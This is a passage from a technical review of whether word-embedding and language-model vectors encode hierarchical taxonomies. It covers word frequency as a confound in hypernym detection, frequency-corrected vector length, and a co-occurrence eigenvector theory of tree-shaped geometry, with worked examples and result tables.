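Local dimension and neighbourhood overlap differ from the null by 45 to 146 standard deviations. Forman curvature also differs from the null, though the GloVe difference of 6.2 is provisional. In both embeddings, the curvature is less negative than in the null because adjacent words share more neighbours, which is the opposite of what a network of hubs and bridges would show.

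### What the training text contributes

The results change if the vectors keep their original lengths. GloVe's relative delta is 0.047, against 0.097 for the matched null, a difference of 5.3 standard deviations. One word has 1,553 links in the neighbour network, compared with 386 in the null. The vectors appear to form a tree around a few hubs, and a researcher who treats short vectors as general words might interpret the hubs as the top of a taxonomy.

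To find out what the text contributes, Quigley trained new GloVe and skip-gram (a Word2Vec method) embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, then on three shuffled copies of the same text. The shuffle moved tokens at random within blocks of 100 million, so each word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours, and no taxonomy could survive. With the original vector lengths, the shuffled GloVe models were still 0.026 below their matched null in relative delta, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on the intact text. For skip-gram, the figures were 0.013 shuffled and 0.010 intact. Word frequency and vector length are therefore enough to produce the low delta.

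With vectors of length 1, the shuffle had the opposite effect on local dimension. It left only 13% of skip-gram's difference from the null and reversed the sign of GloVe's. The low local dimension of the original embeddings therefore depends mostly on which words occur together.

The overlap between neighbourhoods is harder to explain. Shuffled skip-gram models reproduced 91% of the excess, but they did so through hubs, words linked to very many others. Their most connected word had 900 links on average, against 74 in the model trained on intact text. Because the two kinds of model reach a similar curvature through different networks, the source of skip-gram's excess is still unknown. Shuffled GloVe models fell below their own null, which suggests that GloVe's excess comes from co-occurrence. But their vectors had collapsed onto a few directions, and the null had collapsed with them, which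 makes the comparison less direct.

These experiments use one sample of Wikipedia and one model of each kind trained on intact text. They also cover only word embeddings. Nobody has yet applied the same combination of nulls to the hidden states or unembedding vectors of language models.

Quigley also looked for kinds of things in the vectors of 20,000 words, using an algorithm that finds dense clusters. The clusters in the released GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings were mostly lists from recurring document formats: first names, surnames, cities from news datelines, sports teams and decimal numbers. None consisted of animals, colours, emotions, body parts or family relations. In the embeddings trained on Wikipedia, two of eight clusters had a common topic, such as biochemistry. Smaller clusters might look different. A finer setting found 205 clusters in Word2Vec, but Quigley did not inspect them.

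A hierarchy could still exist above the level of single words, with small groups joining into larger ones. Quigley tested this by dividing the words into 800 or 1,000 groups and computing delta for the groups' average vectors. Delta ranged from 1.8 standard deviations below the matched null to 1.4 above it, which leaves the question open.

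## Word frequency: telling the general word by how common it is

Quigley shuffled Wikipedia, which kept the text's word counts but removed its meaning. Vectors trained on the shuffled text still looked tree-like at their original lengths. Word counts can also indicate which word of a pair is the hypernym, which distances cannot do. In English WordNet, always choosing the more common word is right for 73% of noun pairs. A method for finding the direction of a taxonomy in a model's vectors therefore has to beat 73%, not 50%, or work where frequency fails.

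### Why general words are common

Writers can usually call a poodle or a beagle a dog, so *dog* is used in place of all its hyponyms and appears in their contexts. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* points out that most adjectives that fit a poodle, such as *obedient*, also fit a dog. The reverse isn't always true, since *straight-haired* can describe a dog but not a poodle. The distributional inclusion hypothesis holds that a hypernym's contexts include those of its hyponyms. Applied to raw counts, it predicts that *dog* appears at least as often as *poodle* beside every context word, and therefore at least as often overall.

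There are many exceptions. *Bird* is far more common than *vertebrate*, although *vertebrate* is more general. WordNet also lists rare senses of common words, which can make a pair look reversed because corpus counts are usually for words rather than senses. For example, a *cat* is a kind of whip, but *cat* is more common than *whip* only because it also names the animal.

### Four scores and what they do with counts

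Before language models, researchers tried to find hypernyms with count vectors, which list how often each context word appears near the target word. *More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) compared four scores based on these vectors. Each score is used to pick the more general word in a pair that WordNet links by hypernymy.

- WeedsPrec(x, y) is the share of x's context count that falls on context words also seen with y. If it is larger than WeedsPrec(y, x), x is the hyponym.
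- invCL also checks that y has contexts x lacks. It starts from cde(x, y), the sum of the smaller of the two counts for each context word, divided by x's total count. The score is √(cde(x, y) · (1 − cde(y, x))), and again the larger value marks x as the hyponym.
- First-order SLQS compares the entropy of the two words' contexts, which is high when a word's uses are spread evenly over many context words. The word with the higher entropy is the hypernym.
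- Second-order SLQS takes the 50 context words most strongly associated with each target, computes the entropy of each, and compares the medians. A general word should keep company with other general words.

An artificial case shows how frequency affects the first three measures. Suppose there are 100 equally likely context words, and two target words with identical meanings draw their contexts from them at random. The rare word has 50 context tokens and the common word has 1,000. The common word appears beside nearly all 100 context words, so WeedsPrec from rare to common is about 1. The rare word appears beside only about 40 of them, so WeedsPrec in the other direction is about 0.4. The rare word's entropy cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, while the common word's is about 6.6. By both scores the common word is the hypernym, even though the two words mean the same thing. Second-order SLQS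 has no built-in preference for the common word, because both words draw on the same contexts.

On raw counts, invCL ranks the word with more context tokens as the more general one, and that is nearly always the more frequent word. Let X and Y be the total counts of words x and y, and let M be the sum over contexts of the smaller of their two counts. Then invCL(x, y)² = M(Y − M)/(XY), and invCL(y, x)² = M(X − M)/(XY). The first is larger whenever Y is larger than X, whatever the contexts are.

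*Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* shows the same dependence by comparing results with and without added word frequency. Its method factorises a table of PMI values after multiplying each underlying ratio by the target word's frequency relative to the average. On HyperLex, a dataset of graded scores for how far one word is a kind of another, the difference in total vector size had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the scores. Without the added frequency, the correlation was −0.06. But vectors of positive PMI values, with no added frequency and no factorisation, reached 0.32. Although PMI divides frequency out of each count, the sum over all contexts still depends on frequency, probably because common words have non-zero entries for more context words.

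### The baseline on 106,397 pairs

Bott and colleagues took every noun pair linked by hypernymy in the English WordNet and its German counterpart, GermaNet. They removed duplicates and multiword expressions, and set aside pairs such as *dog* and *lapdog*, in which one word contains the other. They also used four smaller benchmarks. For English, they counted contexts within ten words of the target in a corpus of 1.9 billion words. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method chose the right hypernym.

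| Method | WordNet | GermaNet | BLESS | EVALution | Lenci/Benotto | Weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 106,397 | 102,714 | 1,337 | 606 | 1,747 | 1,117 |
| More frequent word | 73.2 | 73.7 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| WeedsPrec | 72.2 | 74.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
| invCL | 73.0 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| First-order SLQS | 71.8 | 74.4 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
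| Second-order SLQS | 65.1 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| Shorter word | 47.3 | 56.1 | 23.2 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 44.8 |

No score beats frequency on WordNet, and the gains on GermaNet are less than a percentage point. Frequency is even more accurate on the compound pairs that Bott and colleagues set aside. It is right for 92.8% of them in English and 98.8% in German, where such compounds are ten times as numerous. A test set that includes these pairs will therefore inflate the score of any method that tracks frequency.

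Two methods can have the same accuracy but succeed on different pairs, so Bott and colleagues also compared individual decisions. WeedsPrec, invCL and first-order SLQS mostly chose the same word as frequency did. They then sorted the non-compound pairs by the hypernym's frequency minus the hyponym's, from highest to lowest, and divided the list into ten equal parts. Frequency and the three scores were almost perfect in the first seven parts, where the hypernym is always the more common word. All four got worse in the eighth part, where the hyponym starts to be the more common word, and were mostly wrong in the last two.

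Second-order SLQS was less accurate than frequency in the first seven parts and more accurate in the last two. That difference alone doesn't show that it detects generality, because a coin toss would differ from frequency in the same way. Its 9.5-point lead over frequency on BLESS is better evidence. But choosing the shorter word is right for only 23.2% of BLESS pairs, so choosing the longer one would be right for up to 76.8%, depending on ties, which is better than any of the four scores. BLESS also contains only 200 concrete nouns and their relations, so a few recurring hypernyms can have a large effect.

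### Scoring each half separately

The hypernym is the more common word in 73.2% of WordNet pairs, so choosing the more common word as the hypernym is 73.2% accurate. By definition, this rule is right for all of those pairs and wrong for the other 26.8%, in which the hyponym is more common. If the two groups have equal weight, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Weighting the two groups equally is a useful correction, but an average accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that a score carries information beyond frequency. Suppose a noisy score has no information about generality, but picks the more common word as the general one 90% of the time when the two words differ greatly in frequency and 70% of the time when they differ a little. If the gaps are wide in the first group, where the general word is more common, and narrow in the second, where it is rarer, the score will be right for 90%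 of the first group and 30% of the second, an average of 60%. Accuracy above 50% in both groups is more convincing, because a score that merely favours common words will fail in the second group, and one that favours rare words will fail in the first.

### Vector length that outlasts the correction

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, found a signal that passes this test. They studied the lengths of skip-gram vectors, which they connect to a quantity called information gain. Let p(c) be the share of context word c in the whole corpus and p(c|w) its share near the word w. The information gain of w is

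KL(w) = Σ p(c|w) · log(p(c|w)/p(c)).

The score is zero for a word whose neighbors appear around it in the same proportions as in text overall, and it rises as those proportions diverge. In a language with four equally common context words, a word that appeared equally often beside two of them and never beside the others would score ln 2, or 0.69. In the 17-million-word corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, *the* scores 0.04 and *stenella*, a genus of dolphins, scores 10.24. Hypernyms occur in more varied contexts than their hyponyms, so they should score lower.

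The link to vector length comes from the form of the skip-gram model. A perfectly trained model makes p(c|w) proportional to q(c) · exp(u_w · v_c), where u_w is the word's vector, v_c is the context word's vector and q is a fixed distribution. For two nearby distributions of this form, the KL divergence is about half the squared distance between their vectors, measured with a matrix G. Here G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. If the vector u₀ stands for the corpus as a whole, then

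2 · KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀).

Oyama and colleagues show that the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors can replace u₀. A word far from that average therefore has unusual contexts. Even without centring or multiplying by G, a vector's squared length followed information gain closely, with a straight line explaining 83% of the variance among words with more than a thousand occurrences.

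Frequency biases both quantities, because a rare word's contexts look particular even when they are not. In the artificial case above, the rare word's true information gain is zero, but its measured gain is at least 0.69 because its 50 context tokens cover at most half of the 100 context words. The average error for the common word is only about 0.05.

Oyama and colleagues estimated this bias by shuffling the corpus ten times and averaging each word's information gain across the shuffles. They subtracted that average from the word's original information gain. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled corpus would have taken too much computation, so for squared length they grouped words of similar frequency and subtracted each group's third-percentile value. The corrected value measures how far a word's squared length exceeds that of the shortest vectors among similarly common words.

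They tested the result on hypernym pairs from four benchmarks, split by whether the hypernym or the hyponym was more common. The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Score | Hypernym more common | Hyponym more common | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| WeedsPrec | 95.1 | 7.6 | 51.3 |
| First-order SLQS | 95.2 | 13.7 | 54.5 |
| Second-order SLQS | 82.7 | 42.8 | 62.8 |
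| Information gain | 96.5 | 17.8 | 57.2 |
| Squared length | 94.1 | 24.9 | 59.5 |
| WeedsPrec, corrected | 46.5 | 51.9 | 49.2 |
| First-order SLQS, corrected | 59.8 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Second-order SLQS, corrected | 50.4 | 69.1 | 59.7 |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| Squared length, corrected | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.8 |

Correction leaves WeedsPrec at chance, so its success came almost entirely from frequency. Corrected squared length stays well above 50% in both columns on all four benchmarks, so frequency is not the only source of its signal, even if it is the main one. Its weakest result is 55.1%, on the reversed pairs of Lenci/Benotto. Corrected length also separated proper nouns from verbs better than raw length did, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.66. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

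The correction slightly lowers accuracy when all 8,158 pairs are pooled in their natural proportions, which the equal weighting doesn't show. Frequency correctly identifies the more general word in 67.5% of pairs, raw squared length in 71.7% and corrected squared length in 70.4%. Accuracy falls because the correction removes frequency, which is a useful clue to which word is more general. A practical system should keep that clue, but a researcher asking what else the vectors contain should remove it.

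Subtracting a low percentile makes the shortest vectors about equal in length across frequencies, but the typical corrected length may still vary with frequency. If it rises and then falls, a score based on length could favour words of middling frequency and beat chance in both groups. Comparing pairs whose two words are equally common would rule this out. The same hypernyms also recur across many pairs, so a few short vectors for words such as *animal* could produce many of the correct answers, much as a trained classifier can memorise parents.

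Whether the hypernym is the more common word in a pair can depend on the corpus. In the counts of Bott and colleagues, it is more common in 62.3% of BLESS pairs. In the smaller corpus of Oyama and colleagues, which was used for all but one of the same pairs, the figure is 57.1%. The result therefore differs between the two corpora for at least one pair in twenty. For a language model, the right counts would be those from its training text.

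### Length and frequency in language models

Claims about language models often treat frequency as generality, although the most frequent tokens are words such as *the* and *of*, which are not hypernyms of anything. *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models (HypLoRA)*, by Yang, Samarth and colleagues, finds frequent tokens near the origin and takes the hyperbolic character of the embeddings as a sign of a latent tree. A summary of the paper equates "frequent" with "abstract" and "rare" with "specific". *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes reports of hyperbolic structure in pretrained models as compelling evidence for the approach. But frequency alone would put common tokens near the origin, so this layout can't count as evidence of a taxonomy until someone shows that hypernyms are nearer the origin than hyponyms of the same frequency.

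The relation between length and frequency also varies between sets of vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its vector's coordinates, which is closely tied to squared length. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that early in the training of OLMo-1B, an open language model, the lengths of the output vectors rise with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fall. At that stage, the lengths of the separate input vectors have hardly changed from their random starting values.

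Insufficient training may explain the rising part of that curve. Oyama and colleagues saw something similar when they trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia for 10 passes instead of 100. Words with fewer than a hundred occurrences had shorter vectors, and the clear relation between vector length and information gain disappeared. A short vector can therefore belong to a general word, a common word or a word the model has barely learned.

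Scaling all vectors to the same length would not remove frequency information from a language model. The model has to give common tokens higher probabilities in an average context. If one token is a hundred times as likely as another, its score must be ln 100, or 4.6, higher. The dot product of a token's unembedding vector with a typical hidden state should therefore rise with the logarithm of the token's frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) used linear regression to predict log frequency from Pythia's output vectors, and found that the vectors encode it early in training. A linear probe can read frequency from such vectors even when their length does not indicate it, so category probes like those of He and colleagues need their frequency control.

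Oyama and colleagues extended their theory to hidden states, but the evidence is weaker. A linear fit between information gain and squared length explained 56% of the variance for RoBERTa, 18% for BERT, 11% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-2. Whitening raised the figure for GPT-2 to 43% and lowered BERT's almost to zero. For hidden states, information gain instead measures how far the model's prediction at one position departs from the overall distribution of words. In a model such as Llama 2, a long hidden state after *dog* would suggest that the next word is unusually predictable, which does not make *dog* a specific concept. Oyama and colleagues ran their hypernym test only on the skip-gram vectors.

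### Frequency in what language models infer

Language models also rely on frequency when they answer questions. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) studied whether models can tell when one statement follows from another. For example, "X talks to Y" follows from "X whispers to Y", because whispering is a kind of talking. Among WordNet verbs, hypernyms had an average frequency of 12.18 and hyponyms 4.13, on a scale where only the ratio matters. A few very common verbs could account for much of that gap, and the averages do not show how often a hypernym is more common than its hyponym.

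Cheng and colleagues' main test set, Levy/Holt, has the same frequency bias. When the conclusion follows from the premise, its verb phrase has an average frequency of 24.3, compared with 10.0 for the premise's. When it doesn't follow, its verb phrase is slightly less frequent on average than the premise's. They divided the items into those that fit this pattern and those that reverse it, then measured AUC for four models before and after fine-tuning on a set of inferences.

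| Model | Before: fits / reverses | After: fits / reverses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 / 61.7 | 85.2 / 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 / 65.0 | 80.8 / 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 57.2 | 83.6 / 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 / 70.6 | 85.3 / 69.7 |

Every model does worse on items that reverse the frequency pattern than on items that fit it. But a model that used only frequency would score 100 on the items that fit and 0 on the reversed ones, and all eight scores on reversed items are above 50, so the models have evidently learned something about entailment as well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens the ability to reason against the frequency pattern, but the scores on reversed items hardly support this, since two rise slightly and two fall slightly. Almost all the improvement is on items that fit the pattern, so an average over the whole test set would make fine-tuning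 look more generally useful than it is.

These results concern answers, not vectors, but they matter for geometry because a direction in a model's hidden states that predicts "follows from" could partly encode "more common than".

### Recent tests of hierarchy rarely match frequency

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test hypernym direction in a language model's vectors on frequency-matched or frequency-reversed pairs. Grammar researchers have better tools, such as *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which provides pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with words from different frequency bands. On one set of passives, average accuracy fell from 80.4% with the most common words to 65.8% with the rarest, while on causatives it hardly changed.

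Two recent studies of hypernymy control for things other than word frequency. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish six relations, including hypernymy and its reverse, from the vectors of two nouns in different sentences. No noun occurred in both training and test, and they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors from the probe's score. To test direction, they required the probe to label a pair correctly in both orders. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored only 0.18 above the random-vector probe on hypernymy, compared with 0.06 for static fastText vectors.

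Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, also reversed the order of their test pairs. They balanced parts of speech and kept the training and test vocabularies separate. With the pairs reversed, accuracy in Llama 3.1 fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy. They argue that a model that truly represents the direction of a relation should do about equally well in both orders.

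Neither control addresses frequency. Random vectors contain no frequency information, so subtracting their score does not remove the effect of frequency. Reversing the word order doesn't remove it either, because a probe that always labels the more common word as the hypernym will get the same pairs right in both orders. On WordNet's direction task, such a probe would score 73% in each order, which could be mistaken for a balanced ability to identify direction. The low scores of Cao and colleagues suggest that their probe did not use even this shortcut very well, although it also had to distinguish hypernymy from part–whole relations, synonymy and unrelated words.

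The figures of Bott and colleagues imply that WordNet has plenty of suitable pairs, with roughly 28,500 non-compound noun pairs in which the hyponym is at least as common as the hypernym. But reversed pairs are not a random sample of the taxonomy, because they will include many technical hypernyms, such as *vertebrate*, and many rare senses, such as the whip called a *cat*. A model could fail on the whip sense because its vector for *cat* mostly represents the animal. Pairs of equally common words, each with one clear sense, would be a fairer test than reversed pairs alone.

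### Direction and tree distance

Frequency is a much poorer guide to tree distance than to direction. It is a property of a single word, so at best it indicates the word's level, not its branch. If all words on the same level of the seven-word tree were equally common, *bird* would have the same frequency as *fish* and *flower*, although it is two edges from *fish* and four from *flower*. Even a probe given every word's exact level would predict the distances only moderately well, and real frequencies are a noisy guide to level.

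Word statistics other than frequency could still produce the distances. Nava and Wyart find that normalised co-occurrence, which divides out word frequency, falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet tree. Frequency is less of a confound for hierarchical orthogonality than for claims about vector length, because Park and colleagues build the vector for *animal* from many animal words and do not rely on how common the word *animal* is.

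Frequency may nevertheless affect how accurately distances can be measured. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares word similarities in models' hidden states with those in the models' word-association behaviour. For one kind of association task, the correlation rises from 0.37 for the least common third of cue words to 0.47 for the most common third. A taxonomy might therefore look clearer among common words simply because the model represents them better. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) analyses words in ten frequency bands and compares the distances between vectors with the gaps between the words' frequency ranks. Both checks would suit a WordNet distance probe.

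## Co-occurrence as the source of tree-shaped geometry

Normalised co-occurrence divides out word frequency but still reflects which words people mention together. Nava and Wyart argue that this is enough to produce tree-shaped geometry. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and word2vec turns that tendency into vectors that split the taxonomy from its broadest branches down to its finest. Their evidence from word counts is good, but their case that Gemma's geometry has the same origin is more indirect, and their reproduction of the parent-child right angle adds less support than it first appears to.

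### From word counts to vectors

Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P_i be word i's overall share. Nava and Wyart measure normalised co-occurrence as

M*_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j).

M* is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. If *bird* and *fish* appear together three times as often as chance predicts, M* is 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1, close to their PMI of 1.1. For a pair that co-occurs at a hundred times the chance rate, PMI is 4.6 and M* is 1.96. The two measures rank pairs in the same order, but a few extreme pairs cannot dominate M*.

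Word2vec normally learns its vectors by passing over a text many times. Nava and Wyart rely on an earlier theoretical result about a close variant of this training, which fits vectors so that their dot products match M* as closely as possible. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Each of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of the word vectors.

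A two-word example shows this. Suppose M* is 1.967 for *bird* with itself and for *fish* with itself, and 0.166 for the pair. One eigenvector has the same entry for both words, and its eigenvalue is 1.967 + 0.166 = 2.13. The other has opposite entries, and its eigenvalue is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The resulting vectors are (1.03, 0.95) for *bird* and (1.03, −0.95) for *fish*, and their dot product is 0.166, which matches M* for the pair. The two words have the same first coordinate and differ only in the sign of the second.

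Nava and Wyart compute their "word2vec" vectors this way, directly from counts, without running word2vec itself. They delete every word in English Wikipedia that is not a WordNet noun, then count pairs up to 16 positions apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They keep 2,048 coordinates to match Gemma-2B.

### How co-occurrence falls with tree distance

The theory assumes that M* depends, on average, only on the number of edges between two words in WordNet. To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six. The average fell steeply, and an exponential curve fitted it well:

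f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

A function like f, which turns a distance into a similarity, is called a kernel. The table also shows each value converted back into a ratio to chance, using (2 + f)/(2 − f).

| Edges apart | f | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

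The first row pairs a word with itself, and its value is high because a word used once in an article tends to appear again. Parents and children co-occur clearly more often than chance, and siblings somewhat more often than chance, but words four edges apart co-occur at close to the chance rate. These values are averages, and the theory does not model how individual pairs vary around them.

Co-occurrence might fall with tree distance only because of how specific a hypernym two words share. Words a few edges apart often share a specific one, such as *bird*, while distant words share only a vague one, such as *organism*. Nava and Wyart therefore grouped word pairs by the depth of their lowest shared hypernym. Co-occurrence still fell with distance within each group, so this depth does not explain the whole decline.

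### The seven-word tree, worked through

With this kernel, the seven-word taxonomy gives a 7 × 7 matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1.967, and the other entries include 0.572 for *animal* and *bird* and 0.166 for *bird* and *fish*. The eigenvectors can be found almost by hand, because swapping two sibling branches leaves all the distances unchanged.

The finest splits are *flower* against *tree* and *bird* against *fish*. The first can be written as a list that assigns 1 to *flower*, −1 to *tree* and 0 to every other word. Multiplying this list by the matrix changes *flower* to f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 and *tree* to −1.80. The other five words stay at 0 because each is equally far from *flower* and *tree*, so the two contributions cancel. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The split between *bird* and *fish* has the same eigenvalue for the same reason.

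For plants against animals, give *plant* the number a, *flower* and *tree* the number b, the three animal words the matching negative numbers, and *organism* 0. Multiplying by the matrix turns *plant* into [f(0) − f(2)]a + 2[f(1) − f(3)]b and *flower* into [f(1) − f(3)]a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]b. For an eigenvector, these must equal λa and λb:

λa = 1.801a + 1.047b
λb = 0.524a + 2.105b

Eliminating a and b gives (λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 0.548, so λ is 2.71 or 1.20. For the larger value, b is 0.87 times a, so all three plant words are on one side and all three animal words are on the other.

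The remaining eigenvectors give the same number to all words on a level: x for *organism*, y for *plant* and *animal*, and z for the four words at the bottom. The same procedure gives three equations:

λx = 1.967x + 1.144y + 0.666z
λy = 0.572x + 2.133y + 1.241z
λz = 0.166x + 0.620y + 2.162z

Their solutions are λ = 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. The seven eigenvalues sum to 7 × 1.967 = 13.77, as they should. Each eigenvector in the table has length 1.

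| Eigenvalue | *organism* | *plant*, *animal* | *flower*, *tree* | *bird*, *fish* | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.28 | None: all words share a sign |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.39, 0.39 | −0.39, −0.39 | Plants against animals |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 0 | *Flower* against *tree* |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | *Bird* against *fish* |
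| 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.35, −0.35 | −0.35, −0.35 | General against specific |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.55, −0.55 | −0.32, −0.32 | 0.32, 0.32 | *Plant* against *flower* and *tree*, reversed for animals |
| 1.06 | 0.50 | −0.53, −0.53 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.22 | Middle level against the other two |

The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals is well separated from its neighbors, so moderate noise in the counts would hardly disturb that split. The finer splits are more sensitive to noise. Their eigenvalue of 1.80 is only 0.07 above that of the general-against-specific contrast, so a little noise could mix them with it. Their eigenvalue is also below the average of 1.967, because siblings co-occur more often than chance, which makes their vectors more alike and leaves less variance in the direction that separates them.

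In this layout, every word has the same squared length, f(0), so the kernel doesn't support the claim that general words have distinctive lengths. The squared distance between two words is 2[f(0) − f(d)], which gives 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for one to four edges. Distance correctly increases with the number of edges, but beyond two edges the differences are so small that noise could easily hide them. A distance probe would have to stretch some directions a great deal to recover the tree.

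### What the theorems guarantee

Nava and Wyart prove that the pattern holds for perfect binary trees of any depth, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. If similarity depends only on tree distance, the eigenvectors can be sorted into two types: those that depend only on a word's level, and those that contrast the two branches below a single word and are zero everywhere else. If similarity is always positive, the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector with a positive entry for every word. If similarity also falls with distance, the leading contrast below each word has one sign throughout one branch and the opposite sign throughout the other.

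The leading contrasts then appear in order from coarse to fine. A tree with one more level than the seven-word tree has a root split with eigenvalue 3.36 under the fitted kernel, followed by two splits at 2.71 and four at 1.80. The same results hold for any fixed number of children per word.

The coarse-to-fine order does not depend on co-occurrence falling with distance. In the equations for plants against animals, the coefficient 1.801 is f(0) − f(2), which is also the eigenvalue of the finest splits. The larger solution is at least f(0) − f(2) for any values of f. If all distinct words co-occurred exactly at chance, the seven eigenvalues would all be 1.967, which also satisfies the theorem. The data therefore have to show that the broad splits stand out clearly and that real similarities follow tree distance closely enough for the theorem to apply.

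The theorems do not cover irregular trees, in which one child has many descendants and its sibling has few, and most of WordNet is irregular in this way. Nava and Wyart treat irregular trees as noisy versions of regular ones. This is reasonable for small departures from regularity, but it is unclear how well it works for a branch such as *animal*, where some children can have far more words under them than others.

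The theorems also do not determine where the general-against-specific contrast ranks among the directions. With the fitted kernel it ranks just behind the finest splits of the seven-word tree, but a different kernel could put it ahead of them. This matters when interpreting the leading directions of real vectors one at a time, because the third direction might separate general words from specific ones instead of separating kinds of things.

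### Tests on Wikipedia counts and on Gemma

Nava and Wyart started from 17,566 nouns that occur in WordNet, in Wikipedia and as single tokens in Gemma. They matched each WordNet sense with the noun that most consistently has that sense, and dropped senses without a clear match. This left 11,735 words. They sampled perfect binary trees of depth 3 from WordNet, with 15 words each. Only 21 words have enough descendants to be the root of such a tree. For each root, they used up to 5,000 trees.

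For each tree, they compared two 15 × 15 matrices of dot products, one from the fitted kernel and one from the word vectors. Comparing individual eigenvectors would be misleading. Flower against tree and bird against fish have equal eigenvalues, for example, so any mixture of those two contrasts is an equally valid eigenvector. Nava and Wyart instead compared the spaces spanned by the leading k eigenvectors:

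g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²,

where the columns of U_k and V_k are the top k eigenvectors of the two matrices, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all their dot products. If the two spaces are the same, g(k) is 1. If one of them is random, it averages k/15. Suppose that the first eigenvectors agree exactly and the second ones are 60 degrees apart. Then g(2) is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625, against 0.133 by chance. To summarise a tree, they add up g(k) − k/15 for all k from 1 to 15. This total is 0 on average for random spaces and 7 for perfect agreement.

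The vectors from Wikipedia counts and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors both aligned with the kernel well above two baselines. The first baseline assigns vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. The second, stricter baseline shuffles each tree's 15 vectors among the positions in that tree. Words from the same topic may have similar vectors without any internal hierarchy. The second shuffle preserves that similarity, so the alignment above this baseline depends on which word is where in the tree.

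The main result held under several variations. It held with a power-law kernel in place of the exponential one. Using trees of depth 2, with seven words each, increased the number of roots from 21 to 144, and alignment beat the stricter shuffle for most of them. Gemma's vectors also aligned when Nava and Wyart centred them without whitening, so the alignment does not depend on whitening. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found hierarchical orthogonality only after whitening.

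Alignment was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama-3.2-1B, a second language model. Nava and Wyart gave the models a bare word such as "Animal", without a surrounding sentence, and used the exact middle layer without searching for a better one. Either choice may explain the weaker alignment. The evidence for unembedding vectors comes from Gemma alone.

There is less evidence than the number of trees suggests, because thousands of trees under one root reuse many of the same words, and one root can lie below another. The 21 roots at depth 3 are also unusual in having so many suitable single-token descendants. The wider set at depth 2 reduces this problem but tests fewer levels.

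The two sets of vectors also provide different tests. The Wikipedia vectors come from the same M* that supplied the kernel, so if Nava and Wyart had kept every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, the dot products would have reproduced the part of M* that vectors can represent. The test shows that the average decline with distance is strong enough to be visible in sets of 15 words. This was not guaranteed, because an average over thousands of pairs can hide a lot of scatter. This test is the main empirical support for the theory.

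Gemma learned its vectors by predicting the next token in three trillion tokens of text, so its alignment is more independent. But Gemma's vectors could follow the WordNet tree for a different reason than the Wikipedia vectors do. Nava and Wyart compare each set of vectors with the kernel, but they don't compare the two sets with each other. Doing so would be a closer test. If co-occurrence shapes Gemma's vectors, word pairs that co-occur much more than their WordNet distance predicts should also be unusually similar in Gemma.

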